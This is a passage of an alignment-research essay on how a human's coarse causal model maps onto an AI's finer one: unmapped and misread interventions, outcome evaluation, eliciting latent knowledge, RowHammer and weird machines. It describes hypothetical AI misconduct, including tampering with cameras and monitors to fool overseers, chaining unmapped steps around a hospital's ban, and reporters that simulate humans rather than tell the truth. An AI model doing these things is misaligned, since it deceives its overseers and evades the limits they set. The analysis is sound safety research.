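In any one context, though, a partial setting has the same result as a complete one. Setting X3←1 alone leads to the same state as setting X3←1 and fixing the other 32 votes at whatever those voters would have chosen anyway. The complete setting has a counterpart, which fixes the group's total at 20 or at 21. So a partial setting lacks a counterpart only because the right one depends on details that the person's model leaves out, in this case how voter 3 was leaning.

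Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, describe such cases as "only a partial intervention on a high-level variable". Their main example is a climate model whose low level records wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid over the equatorial Pacific. The high level has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, which can take a value corresponding to El Niño. Changing the wind at a single grid point would typically be a partial intervention on the wind variable. People reason with totals, averages or patterns most of the time, so this class of interventions is likely to be large.

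### Overlapping settings: two halves of a pixel grid

In the pixel-grid model, the person knows only the number of black pixels in the upper half (UH) and in the left half (LH). The 2,500 pixels of the upper left quarter belong to both halves.

Suppose the grid starts out white and the AI sets every pixel in the upper half. If it makes the upper left quarter black and the upper right quarter white, then UH = 2,500 and LH = 2,500. If it swaps the two colors, UH is still 2,500 but LH = 0. UH←2,500 predicts that LH stays at 0, which is wrong in the first case, even though it looks like the natural counterpart in both cases because the AI has fixed UH completely.

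The formula for ω_τ rules out UH←2,500 in both cases. LH can only lie between 2,500 and 5,000 if the upper left quarter is black, and between 0 and 2,500 if it is white, whereas UH←2,500 would let LH take any value from 0 to 5,000. The only interventions with a counterpart are those that set all 7,500 pixels in the two halves at once and those confined to the lower right quarter, whose pixels neither count includes.

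In this example, the person's two variables look independent but are not. Nothing is missing from the AI's action, at least as far as UH is concerned. Beckers and Halpern point out that the person's model would be a strong abstraction if it had a single count for the two halves together. Painting the upper half would then be an ordinary partial setting.

The ideal gas law raises the same difficulty from the person's side. Beckers and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to speak of changing a gas's temperature while keeping its pressure and volume constant. For a fixed amount of gas, the law ties the three quantities together, so an AI that speeds up the molecules in a sealed container raises both the temperature and the pressure.

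The map can be free of gaps even when there is overlap. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which the low-level model has one variable with four values and the high-level model writes that value as two binary digits. Every setting of the low-level variable has a correct high-level counterpart, but that counterpart always sets both digits. A person who wants to set only one digit and leave the other to chance therefore can't do so by setting the low-level variable.

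### False nulls: changing only the mass

In Beckers and Halpern's energy example, setting the mass M alone maps to "do nothing". Given the formulas for kinetic energy, K = ½MV², and potential energy, P = 9.81MH, this leads to a contradiction, for example in a context where the velocity V, the height H and the mass are all 1.

- Under M←1, the energies are K = 0.5 and P = 9.81.
- Under M←2, they are K = 1 and P = 19.62.
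- Under M←10, they are K = 5 and P = 98.1.

All three interventions have the same counterpart, so the high-level model makes the same prediction for each. A correct prediction would have to equal a different pair of numbers for each intervention, so the model can be right about at most one of them.

The problem extends beyond mass. If all three low-level quantities can take any positive value, ω_τ gives the following results in the same context.

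| Low-level intervention | Counterpart | Predicted (K, P) | Actual (K, P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V←2 | "Do nothing" | (0.5, 9.81) | (2, 9.81) |
| H←2 | "Do nothing" | (0.5, 9.81) | (0.5, 19.62) |
| M←2 | "Do nothing" | (0.5, 9.81) | (1, 19.62) |
| (V, M)←(2, 2) | K←4 | (4, 9.81) | (4, 19.62) |
| (H, M)←(2, 2) | P←39.24 | (0.5, 39.24) | (1, 39.24) |
| (V, H)←(2, 2) | None | None | (2, 19.62) |
| (V, H, M)←(2, 2, 2) | (K, P)←(4, 39.24) | (4, 39.24) | (4, 39.24) |

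Only the last row is right. The row that sets velocity and height together is an overlapping setting, because both energies depend on mass. The other five are false nulls. In the rows for (V, M) and (H, M), the counterpart is correct for one energy but wrongly leaves the other untouched.

False nulls are defined in the human's causal model, so a program that searched for actions without counterparts would find only one row in this table and miss the five misread ones.

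The source of the error is easier to see in Beckers and Halpern's Example 3.18, which has three independent binary variables, X1, X2 and X3. The high-level variables are Y1, which is 1 if X1 or X3 is 1, and Y2, which is 1 if X2 or X3 is 1. For example, two rooms could each have their own lamp (X1 and X2), with a shared light (X3) that shines into both. The person knows only whether each room is lit (Y1 and Y2).

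Switching off the shared light, X3←0, maps to "do nothing", even though it darkens both rooms if the shared light was on and both lamps were off. The mapping depends on which high-level states remain possible after an intervention. Each lamp can still be on or off, so each room can still be lit or dark. Because every high-level state remains possible, the formula classes the intervention as one that changes nothing.

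The same contradiction appears in the probabilities. If each of the three lights is on half the time, both rooms are dark with probability 1/8 when nobody intervenes and 1/4 after X3←0, but the high-level model has to give a single probability for "do nothing". Beckers and Halpern show that, unless both probabilities are zero, they can be equal only if the shared light is never on when nobody intervenes.

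The example has 27 low-level interventions, including "do nothing", and going through them one by one gives this count:

| Result under ω_τ | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every context | 17 | X1←1, X3←1 |
| False null | 7 | X3←0, (X1, X2)←(0, 1) |
| Overlapping setting, no counterpart | 3 | X1←0, X2←0, (X1, X2)←(0, 0) |

Beckers and Halpern list only (X1, X2)←(0, 0) as having no counterpart, but by their formula X1←0 and X2←0 have none either. Switching off the first lamp (X1←0) rules out only the state in which the first room is lit and the second is dark, and no high-level intervention rules out only that state.

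Partial settings become false nulls when a variable's range has no limits, as with the pumps' unlimited flow rates. Jørgensen and colleagues show that this leads to a contradiction in a high-level model that keeps only the sum of two real-valued variables. If the AI sets one of them to x while the other equals 1, the model would have to predict a sum of x + 1 for every x at once.

### Taking an intervention off the list

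Beckers and Halpern restore an abstraction in both examples by disallowing the interventions that cause the problem. For the moving object, they allow only "do nothing" and interventions that set velocity, height and mass together. The energy model is then a τ-abstraction, and they call it sensible and useful.

A scientist who plans to study energies can decide never to change the mass alone, and the model will then be right about every experiment she runs. Beckers and colleagues give two reasons for restricting the list of allowed interventions. The modeller may have no interest in some of them, and others may not be feasible. Neither reason applies to an action that an AI can take and might have a motive to take. Removing an intervention from the list changes what the theorem covers, but the AI can still carry it out unless some mechanism prevents it.

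The repair of Example 3.18 keeps only the interventions that include X3←0. There are nine of these, since each lamp can be turned on, turned off or left alone, and they correspond one to one to the nine high-level interventions. The agreement is perfect, but "do nothing" in the person's model now means switching off the shared light and leaving the lamps alone. This is mathematically valid, and a laboratory that always keeps the shared light off could use the model. But the list no longer includes actually doing nothing, so if a person asked an AI to leave the rooms as they are, nothing in the repaired abstraction would match the request.

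### Merged causes: two kinds of cholesterol

An intervention can be misread without being a false null. When a diet raises total cholesterol, the person's model correctly represents the rise. The error is in the next step of the model, where a given rise has the same effect on heart disease however it came about.

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this case with made-up numbers. LDL and HDL cholesterol vary independently around 0, each with variance 1, and a heart-disease score averages 2·LDL − HDL. In ordinary data, people whose total cholesterol is one unit higher score half a unit higher on average. A model that treats the total as the cause therefore predicts that any diet that raises the total by 1 will raise the score by 0.5.

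| Diet | Change in total | Actual change in score | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises LDL by 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Raises HDL by 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Raises each by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model correctly predicts the effect of diets that raise both kinds equally, but for diets that raise only HDL, it gets even the direction of the effect wrong. Reversing the arrow, so that heart disease causes total cholesterol, does not help, because the problem is the variable itself. A diet that raises LDL by 0.5 raises the score by 1 and the total by 0.5, while the reversed model predicts that a score higher by 1 goes with a total higher by only 1/6. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that, for the interventions they consider and under one of their interpretations, no causal model with only these two variables is valid.

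According to Beckers and colleagues, the people who built the climate model tried to prevent this kind of error from the start by requiring every intervention on the high-level wind variable to have a well-defined effect on the temperature variable, no matter which low-level wind pattern carried it out.

When a model merges several causes into one, its accuracy can depend on who chooses how to carry out an intervention. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, a figure can go to one of three positions on the left or three on the right. On the left, two positions carry a reward of +1 and the nearest one carries −1. A model that distinguishes only left from right predicts a reward of +1 with probability 2/3 for going left. That is correct if the figure picks one of the three left positions at random, but a figure that always takes the shortest walk gets −1 every time. Random variation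 in who does what, and how, can keep a coarse model accurate on average, but an AI that picks the easiest or most effective way of doing something removes that variation.

### Outside actions: rewiring, changed contexts and a third pump

Many things an AI could do cannot be described as setting variables to constants, even in its own model.

Suppose the AI rewires the valve so that it closes whenever pump 2 runs. This replaces the equation C = 0 with C = P2. The patient then recovers if the staff switch on only pump 1, but not if they switch on pump 2, with or without pump 1. No setting of the variables, including C←0 and C←1, has this pattern of effects.

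Which actions count as outside depends on which interventions the framework can express. Jørgensen and colleagues let an intervention replace an equation with a new one that uses no additional inputs. Their framework could express a change that makes recovery require two pumps instead of one, because recovery already depends on both. Rewiring the valve remains outside the framework because it makes the valve depend on a pump for the first time.

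The paper gives an example with three quantities. Ordinarily Y equals X plus random noise, and Z is unrelated to both. After a certain action, Y also depends on Z. Anyone who checked only X and Y would see Y responding half as strongly to X as before, and might misread the action as an intervention that makes only that change. The model would then predict that Y and Z are still unrelated, although their correlation is now about 0.63. If interventions are instead assumed never to create new dependencies, the action is left unmapped because it corresponds to no intervention.

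An AI could also act on something that its model treats as context. Persuading the staff to switch on pump 2 changes the exogenous variable E2, but the result is the same as P2←1, so it counts as a partial setting. Other changes of context have no equivalent setting. Suppose recovery also depends on whether the patient's infection responds to the drug, which both models take as given. An AI that made the infection treatable would change what the pumps accomplish without setting the pumps, the valve or the recovery to any value. Both models could still predict the result, since each has a prediction for the new context, but neither contains an intervention that produces that context. The boundary between context and intervention will probably move as an AI becomes able to change more things. In Halpern and Piermont's example, the interest rate is context for a borrower but a choice for the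 Federal Reserve.

Finally, an action can add something that the AI's model has no variable for. Suppose the staff have switched on neither of the old pumps, the AI connects a third pump to the line, and the patient recovers. R←1 nearly describes this, but it would keep the patient well even with the valve closed, which a third pump cannot do. The AI can add a variable P3 to its own model. The old state map does not include P3, so it translates the result as D = 0 and R = 1, a recovery with no pump running. Under the utility 10R − D, that is worth 10, one more than the same recovery on a pump the person knows about.

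## Testing whether an unmapped intervention still gets a value

An intervention can lack a counterpart in the person's model even though the model can describe its result. After the AI starts pump 1, for example, the person can say that one or two pumps are running and that the patient has recovered. The missing counterpart blocks a value transfer that has to translate the action, but not one that only has to translate the result.

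Whether ω covers an action is a separate question from whether τ covers its result, but the answers are related under the derived map ω_τ. If X←x has a counterpart, τ must translate every low-level state in which X has the value x, including the actual result. But τ can also translate the result of an action that has no counterpart, as with starting pump 1.

### Scoring results instead of actions

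Outcome evaluation scores an action in context e by the formula

U(τ(M_L(e, X←x))).

The AI's model predicts the low-level state that follows from the action, the state map τ translates it into a high-level state, and the person's utility function U scores that state. If τ is total and U covers every high-level state, the formula gives a number for every intervention, mapped or not. In the pump model, 81 interventions in four contexts yield 324 values, including 144 for the 36 unmapped interventions. An AI that does not know the context can average each intervention's values across the contexts, weighted by the probability it assigns to each context.

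The formula also corrects the misread interventions. It gives closing the valve while both pumps run its true value of −2, whereas looking up the counterpart gave 8. In the energy example, translating the results gives the right energies in all seven rows, up from one when looking up counterparts.

All low-level states that share a description get the same score. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) similarly treats the outcomes people care about as sets of possible worlds. For example, the outcome that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is the set of all possible worlds in which it stands there. In the pump model, the four states described by "one pump running and the patient recovered" are each worth 9. There are four because either pump could be the one running and the valve could be open or closed.

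Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, start from a practical version of the same idea. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault by operating a large array of sensors and actuators. Many of its action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but people can still judge the consequences the AI predicts. One of their examples is in effect a state map. The AI might represent what is at each point in space, while a person only distinguishes whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. A simple function can find the diamond's coordinates and check which of these places they belong to, without translating anything the AI did to the actuators.

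### Completing a partial setting

In outcome evaluation, the AI's model makes every prediction, and the person's model supplies only the descriptions and utilities. If the person's model is a constructive abstraction, it can also make some of the predictions, even for partial settings. This is because forcing a variable to take the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing else, which the example of voter 3 already relied on.

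This is the composition property of causal models. In slightly different notation, Halpern, in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, states it as

(W_x(e) = w and Y_x(e) = y) ⇒ Y_xw(e) = y,

where Y_x(e) is the value of Y in context e after X←x, and Y_xw(e) is its value when the intervention also includes W←w. The property is easy to verify for an acyclic model. The state that follows from X←x already has W = w. It therefore still satisfies all the equations after the constant w replaces W's own equation, and an acyclic model has only one solution.

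Galles and Pearl, in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), offered a proof that composition and effectiveness together characterise models without feedback. Effectiveness means that a variable takes whatever value an intervention gives it. Halpern found problems in their proof that the two properties are complete, meaning that every general truth about such models follows from them. Completing a partial setting requires only that composition is true in all such models, which is not disputed.

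Let i be an intervention that sets some members of a cluster, leaves others alone and sets no ignored variable.

1. Solve the AI's model for i in context e, and call the resulting state s.
2. Look up the values that s gives to the cluster members that i left alone. Add settings of those members to those values, and call the enlarged intervention i⁺.
3. By composition, applied once for each added variable, i⁺ also leads to s.
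4. Since i⁺ sets the whole cluster, it has a counterpart ω(i⁺), which sets the cluster's high-level variable to the value that τ computes from the cluster.
5. A constructive abstraction predicts mapped interventions correctly, so the person's model predicts τ(s) for ω(i⁺).

Hence τ(M_L(e, i)) = M_H(τ_E(e), ω(i⁺)). If i touches several clusters, the same steps complete each of them.

For P1←1, take the two contexts in which the staff have left pump 1 off, (E1, E2) = (0, 0) and (0, 1).

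| Context (E1, E2) | Result (P1, P2, C, R) | Completed intervention | Counterpart | Value | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (P1, P2)←(1, 0) | D←1 | 9 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (P1, P2)←(1, 1) | D←2 | 8 | 9 |

Starting pump 1 saves the patient in the first context and runs a pump unnecessarily in the second. If the AI knows that pump 1 is off and thinks that pump 2 is on with probability q, starting pump 1 is worth 9(1 − q) + 8q = 9 − q on average, and doing nothing is worth 9q. Starting pump 1 is better when q is below 0.9.

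The completed intervention is only used to work out what the partial setting does. Nobody has to carry it out, and nobody could choose it without knowing the context. But it lets us extend a preference over actions to P1←1. A person who has ranked D←1, D←2 and "do nothing" has thereby ranked starting pump 1 in each context, at least if they care only about results.

Completion mostly works for the pumps, even though the valve prevents the person's model from being a constructive abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense. Of the 36 unmapped interventions, 32 complete to interventions that the person's model predicts correctly in every context. The model already predicted 41 mapped interventions correctly, which brings the total to 73 out of 81. The other eight all close the valve without intervening on recovery.

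Overlapping settings can be completed too. If the AI sets only the upper half of the pixel grid, also setting the lower left quarter to its actual colours extends the intervention to all 7,500 pixels included in either count. This larger intervention has a counterpart in the human's causal model.

Another completion always works but achieves little. Beckers and Halpern note that if τ reaches every high-level state, an intervention that sets every low-level variable has a counterpart that sets every high-level variable. One can therefore complete any intervention by fixing every low-level variable at the value the intervention leads to. Closing the valve with both pumps on then becomes (D, R)←(2, 0). This is correct, but it amounts to telling the person that two pumps are running and that something has prevented the recovery, so the person's model predicts nothing. With a constructive abstraction,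 one needs to complete only the clusters that the action touches, and the person's model predicts the rest.

### Results without a description

If τ does not cover the result, outcome evaluation gives no value. Beckers (2025) argues in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that many ordinary concepts have no stable state map. "Civil war" and "being grateful" can be causes and effects, but speakers have never decided which microscopic states count as a civil war or as being grateful. Knowing more about those states would not settle the question, because it also depends on a decision speakers have not made.

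*The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes a more general difficulty. Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which people infer from what they see and hear. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, each of these variables corresponds to in the world or in another model. For example, someone might want ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe they are. If there are no ghosts, no low-level state determines how happy they are. The state map then has a gap whichever action the AI takes, even if that action has a counterpart in the human's model.

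The AI's model may also lack the variables needed to compute τ. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions using principles about memes and sociology that never refer to what individual people believe or prefer. They think one could still translate those principles into predictions about individuals, but the AI's model would not simply be a finer version of a person's. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which neither model is a coarser version of the other.

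A small gap in τ can leave an action without an expected utility. Suppose again that the person has no description for a pump running in reverse, and that an action leads to such a state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to a result worth 9. If the missing state is no worse than the worst state the person can describe (−2) and no better than the best (10), the action is worth between 8.89 and 9.01. The lower bound depends on assuming that nothing outside the person's model is worse than the worst state in it, and the person has little reason to believe that.

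Christiano and colleagues worry less about borderline cases. They require the AI to answer correctly only when the answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood the situation. They argue that once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. This standard is reasonable for keeping people safe, but it helps less with values such as fairness, where borderline cases are common.

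For long-term results that nobody can yet describe, they suggest leaving the judgement to people's future selves. A person would judge only what happens to them over the next 24 hours, and use that to choose which possible future version of themselves to trust. That version would choose a later one, and so on, until someone understood enough to judge the distant future. They accept the risk that small errors could accumulate along this chain, because people already take that risk in ordinary life, where today's choices affect who they will be tomorrow.

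### An injury that no variable records

A total state map can still discard something that people value. Change the pump example so that closing the valve no longer stops the recovery but gives the patient a lasting injury, L. The equations for R and L are now:

- R = 1 if at least one pump runs; otherwise R = 0
- L = C

The person's model is the same as before, so τ ignores both C and L.

The AI's model now has five variables and 243 interventions, of which 135 are mapped. The person's model predicts all 135 correctly in every context and is a constructive abstraction even by Beckers and Halpern's strict definition. Completion also gives correct predictions for the other 108 interventions. Yet with both pumps running, outcome evaluation gives a value of 8 whether the valve is open or closed. If the person would subtract 20 on learning of the injury, closing the valve is really worth −12.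 The AI would be indifferent between the two, so any advantage in closing the valve, however slight, would make it do so.

The strict definition's guarantee about ignored variables holds here, and it is why the injury goes unnoticed. If the injury had affected the recovery, at least one prediction would have been wrong. Outcome evaluation needs a different guarantee. Let W be the utility that the person would assign to low-level states if they understood them fully. Then

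if τ(s) = τ(s′), then W(s) = W(s′)

must hold for all low-level states s and s′. This resembles the Abstract Invariance Condition, except that it concerns what people value and not what causes what. Comparing the two models' predictions cannot test it, because neither model contains W.

The missing variable may be one the person already cares about. Wentworth points out that people care about the happiness of people they have never met or thought about. He explains this by supposing that a mental model can represent a variable without computing its value. A nurse would care about the injury as soon as somebody mentioned it, but a modeller who recorded only what the nurse thinks about at work would leave it out.

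The nurse's past choices would not reveal the omission either. As Wentworth notes, people's choices carry no information about how much they value things that those choices never affect. The nurse never closes the valve, so she never has to weigh the injury against anything. A utility function inferred from her behaviour could fit every choice she has made and still have no term for the injury.

### The same result by a different route

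Outcome evaluation gives equal scores to actions with equal results. In the original pump model, suppose the staff have switched on only pump 1. If the AI does nothing, one pump runs and the patient recovers, which is worth 9. If the AI closes the valve and brings about the recovery by some other means, (C, R)←(1, 1), the result is also worth 9. The two actions would not be equivalent to a patient who had consented to the drug but not to the other treatment.

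A utility function on low-level states could capture that difference, since the valve is open in one state and closed in the other. In other cases, even the low-level states are identical. If voter 3 was going to vote in favour anyway, then by composition, forcing her to do so leads to the same state as not interfering. Many people would still object to the forced vote, but a utility function on states must give both cases the same value, however detailed the states are. To reflect the objection, the function would also need to take the intervention as an input.

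This also limits the completion argument. Completing an intervention preserves its result but not always its value. For example, completing X3←1 means fixing all 33 votes in the group, which someone who objects to forcing votes would find much worse than forcing one.

Christiano and colleagues are mainly concerned with the history behind a result. Suppose an AI has made sure people look safe and happy on camera. They might be actors or automata, the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or tiny computers might control some of their neurons. The AI's answers must distinguish these histories from the ordinary one, in which people look safe and happy because they are, but it does not have to explain the technology involved.

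They illustrate the standard with a chair. If someone replaces a chair with an identical one at 7:05, the room looks the same at 7:06. It would still be plainly wrong to say that nothing has happened to the chair, since the room looks the same only because someone chose a matching replacement.

By this standard, an AI need not report some interventions that the person's model cannot express. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when Alice asks him for a random number. Alice expects no explanation beyond randomness, so Christiano and colleagues accept "randomness" as an answer. But if the machines make him say "Paris" when she asks for the capital of France, it would be false to say he answered from memory, because Alice has a rough model of how people recall facts and the machines have replaced the process it describes. An AI that could steer many apparently random choices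 might gain considerable influence without giving a false answer. Christiano and colleagues discuss this danger separately, as subtle manipulation.

### Predictions that the person cannot check

Even with a complete state map and the right utilities, the person still needs to know what state the action will lead to. People usually see only some evidence of the state, such as a video. In the vault example, the AI looks for actions that produce camera footage people rate highly. It may find one that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, so that the footage looks perfect even though the diamond is gone.

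The same can happen with the pumps if the AI's model includes a monitor S, which normally shows whether the patient has recovered. With both pumps running, closing the valve and forcing the monitor to show "recovered", (C, S)←(1, 1), is worth −2, but someone who relied on the monitor would score it at 8.

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report what it knows about events that the camera does not show. In the simplest proposal, people train a reporter, an added part of the model that answers questions, on scenes in which they are confident of the right answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training:

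- The direct translator takes the AI's own picture of the situation and translates it into the person's terms. In effect, it applies τ.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage.

The two disagree when the footage would fool people, and people cannot supply reliable training answers for those cases. Worse, if people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator fits those answers better.

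Several strategies for favouring the direct translator have counterexamples. One is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulated an extremely careful human would also pass this training, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Another is to penalise complicated reporters, since simulating a person requires a model of how that person thinks. But translation gets more complicated as the AI's model grows, until simulating the person is simpler. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising the reporter's computation time, though they give a possible counterexample to that too. They reject a strategy if they can think of a single plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples show that these strategies are not guaranteed to work, but not that trained systems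 will actually deceive people.

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the vault example, the part of that map that matters is τ. If the owner could get a truthful answer to whether the diamond is still in the room, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked, so their causal model would not need a counterpart for the action.

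Wentworth gives a grimmer example of judging results by their appearance. An AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The pictures mostly come from the news, and people rank a world low if they notice mass graves in them. The AI concludes that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would avoid the pictures, but people lack the processing power to work out all the consequences, and their models may predict some of them wrongly. Some actions may not fit their models at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted a premodern thinker's model of the world. Such actions are unmapped interventions, so judging actions is not a general solution to the difficulty of judging results.

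A follow-up essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, adds that even a perfect model of human judgement would not be enough, because an AI that used it to search through options would find the ones that look best to people, which may not be the best ones.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, questioned in a reply to Wentworth's essay whether people should want the AI to rely on its own predictions. An AI that believed the moon was made of blue cheese could make plans that a person had good reason to distrust, even if it had their utility function exactly right. He proposed that the AI should start from the person's prior beliefs as well as their utilities. If the evidence would lead the person to trust the AI's model, an AI that reasoned from the person's prior would come to trust it too, so nothing would be lost. Since people's actual beliefs are often poor, he meant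 the prior they would endorse on reflection. Another reply suggested that a solution should specify when the person defers to the AI's model and how to translate its variables when they do.

Completion can reduce how much the person has to defer to the AI. The person can evaluate starting pump 1 by checking whether pump 2 is running and using their own model to predict the rest. To evaluate closing the valve, they have to either accept the AI's prediction that the patient will not recover or learn what the valve does.

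## Judging whether the dangerous options are the unmapped ones

The case for worrying about unmapped interventions has three premises:

1. The value transfer scores only mapped interventions.
2. The worst options are disproportionately unmapped.
3. The AI has reason to take them.

If all three are true, the AI has no human values to guide it in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, and it has an incentive to get into those cases.

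### When an action goes without a score

The premise that unmapped interventions can't be scored holds for a transfer of preferences over actions, but not for outcome evaluation, which can score them. The premise also leaves out misread interventions, which get a wrong score.

A missing score becomes dangerous when the AI pursues another goal and the transferred values only limit what it may do. An AI that simply picks the action with the highest score never picks one without a score. But suppose both pumps are running, and the hospital tells the AI to use as little of the drug as possible but forbids any action whose counterpart the person values below 5. Switching off both pumps corresponds to D←0, which is worth 0, so it is forbidden. Closing the valve saves just as much of the drug, but the ban does not apply to it if the map gives it no counterpart. The ban also permits it if the map,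 like Beckers and Halpern's, treats it as "do nothing", which is worth 8.

The AI could also stop pump 1 and then stop pump 2. Neither step has a counterpart, so neither breaks the rule, but together they do what the rule forbids.

### Memory errors that the programmer's model rules out

It is hard to test whether the worst options in a hospital or an election are unmapped, because nobody has written down the finer model of either. Computing is a better place to look. Programmers treat memory as a set of separate boxes. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) explains that using one address should not change the data at any other. In real chips, the cells are so close together that they interfere with one another electrically, and very intensive use of one location can change the data next to it.

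*RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016), a summary of that study, reports such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. A two-gigabyte module could have as many as 10 million errors. The errors were repeatable, since more than 70% of the affected cells failed in all ten repetitions of a test. Other researchers later used these errors to take over an entire computer. The earliest affected module dated from 2010, so the programmer's model seems to have been right about older chips and become wrong as manufacturers made the cells smaller.

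In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such errors on a separate graphics card, the kind of hardware that runs most machine-learning models. They found only eight, but a single badly placed error cut the accuracy of the models they tested by 56% to 80%. *GPUThor* (2026) reports 18,000 to 94,000 errors on each of four types of card. The 2025 technique yields 19 to 658 on the same cards, so the increase came entirely from a better search.

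This is good evidence that actions outside a person's model can do serious damage, but weaker evidence that such actions are unmapped. A programmer can easily describe the action of reading the same data over and over. Her model wrongly predicts that nothing else will change, so the action is a false null. Ordinary testing tends to miss the errors because they appear only after extremely many accesses. Kim and colleagues estimate that a test that reveals all of them could take days or weeks. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages from separate sandboxes. This may be another false null, but that is an interpretation, not a finding of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) report for METR and Redwood Research.

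### Weird machines

Computer security also has a theory of states that nobody intended. Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, starts from the program a developer meant to write, which he models as a machine with a finite number of states. A real computer imitates that machine. A partial map sends states of the computer to states of the intended program, much like the partial state maps of Geiger and colleagues. It divides the computer's states into three kinds:

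- Sane states correspond to a state of the intended program.
- Transitory states occur briefly on the way from one sane state to another.
- Weird states are all the others.

Programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states, and memory disturbance errors are another. In a weird state, the computer keeps applying the program's ordinary steps to data they were not designed for. Each further input then works as an instruction to an accidental computer, which Dullien calls a weird machine. Nobody knows beforehand what these instructions do, so the attacker has to find out.

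One reason to expect danger from unmapped options is that security guarantees describe the intended program, so they need not hold in a weird state. Dullien adds that even experts routinely misjudge which faults an attacker can use. In several well-known cases, including memory disturbance errors, much of the field was convinced that a fault was useless to attackers until somebody exploited it.

But Dullien also proves that a weird state can be harmless. His example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs and should release a secret only to someone who sends the right password. He writes one version that keeps the pairs in a plain list of fixed positions, and another that keeps them in a chain where each entry records where the next one is. He assumes an unrealistically strong attacker who can pause the program at any moment and change any one bit of memory outside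 a few protected cells.

In the chained version, one changed bit sends the program to the wrong place in memory, and a few ordinary requests then extract another user's secret. In the plain version, a changed bit can have five kinds of effect. Three lead from one sane state to another, and two lead to weird states, such as one in which two entries have the same password. Dullien shows that an attacker who can't change a bit could get the same output with at most 10,000 extra requests, which is negligible when there are about 4 billion possible passwords.

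So a state can lack a counterpart without being dangerous. The danger depends on how much else relies on the altered part. In the chained version, the stored data determine where the program looks next, so one small error can redirect everything that follows. Both versions implement the same intended program, so a person who knew only that program could not tell which one was safe.

### Most unmapped interventions are trivial

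Making voter 3 vote in favour is an unmapped action that rarely changes the winner. It does so about 4% of the time if each of the 99 voters independently favours the proposition with probability 0.5, and 0.4% of the time if that probability is 0.6.

No partial setting can lead to a worse result than the worst one that mapped interventions can reach, because completing a partial setting gives a mapped intervention with the same result. The same is true of overlapping settings. However, this limit applies to what the model permits, not to what the AI can do. A system that writes to individual voters might be able to sway 20 of them but have no way to fix all 33 votes in a group.

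The pump example allows an exact check. The worst possible result is two pumps running and no recovery, worth −2. Running all 81 interventions in all four contexts gives 324 cases, and 36 of them end this way.

| Type of intervention | Share of all cases | Share of the worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unmapped | 44% | 44% |
| Misread | 5% | 14% |
| Mapped and correctly predicted in every context | 51% | 42% |

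The unmapped interventions have exactly their fair share of the worst results. The misread ones have almost three times theirs.

Many catastrophes are easy to describe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving. If both trains turn, they crash. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the crash, 0. An AI that agrees with them about the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause it, using switches that everybody knows about.

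A defender of the premise can reply that people have already taken precautions against the harms they can foresee, such as locking doors, passing laws and guarding polling stations, so unforeseen options should make up a larger share of the harmful ones that remain. This seems right, and the pump example shows how strong the effect can be. If the hospital blocks every mapped intervention that the person's model predicts will lead to the worst result, 21 of the 36 worst cases remain, and 16 of those are unmapped.

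If the hospital adopts a better safeguard, one that makes it impossible to set the patient's recovery directly whatever else the AI does at the same time, only nine of the worst cases remain. Five are misread and four are unmapped. The four unmapped cases are dangerous because they close the valve, as the other five do. They also set one pump and leave the other alone, but that is incidental to the danger.

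### What would give the AI a motive

An AI can have dangerous options but no reason to use them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing an equally random objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective. Marklund and colleagues state conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe and catastrophe results from the AI's competence. A randomly chosen unmapped action is therefore probably harmless, and the danger depends on what the AI is selecting for.

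They are most concerned about objectives, such as outcome evaluation, that score outcomes regardless of how the AI brought them about. Outcome evaluation solves the problem of actions without a score, but it also gives the AI a reason to search all its actions, including those nobody can describe, for whichever scores best.

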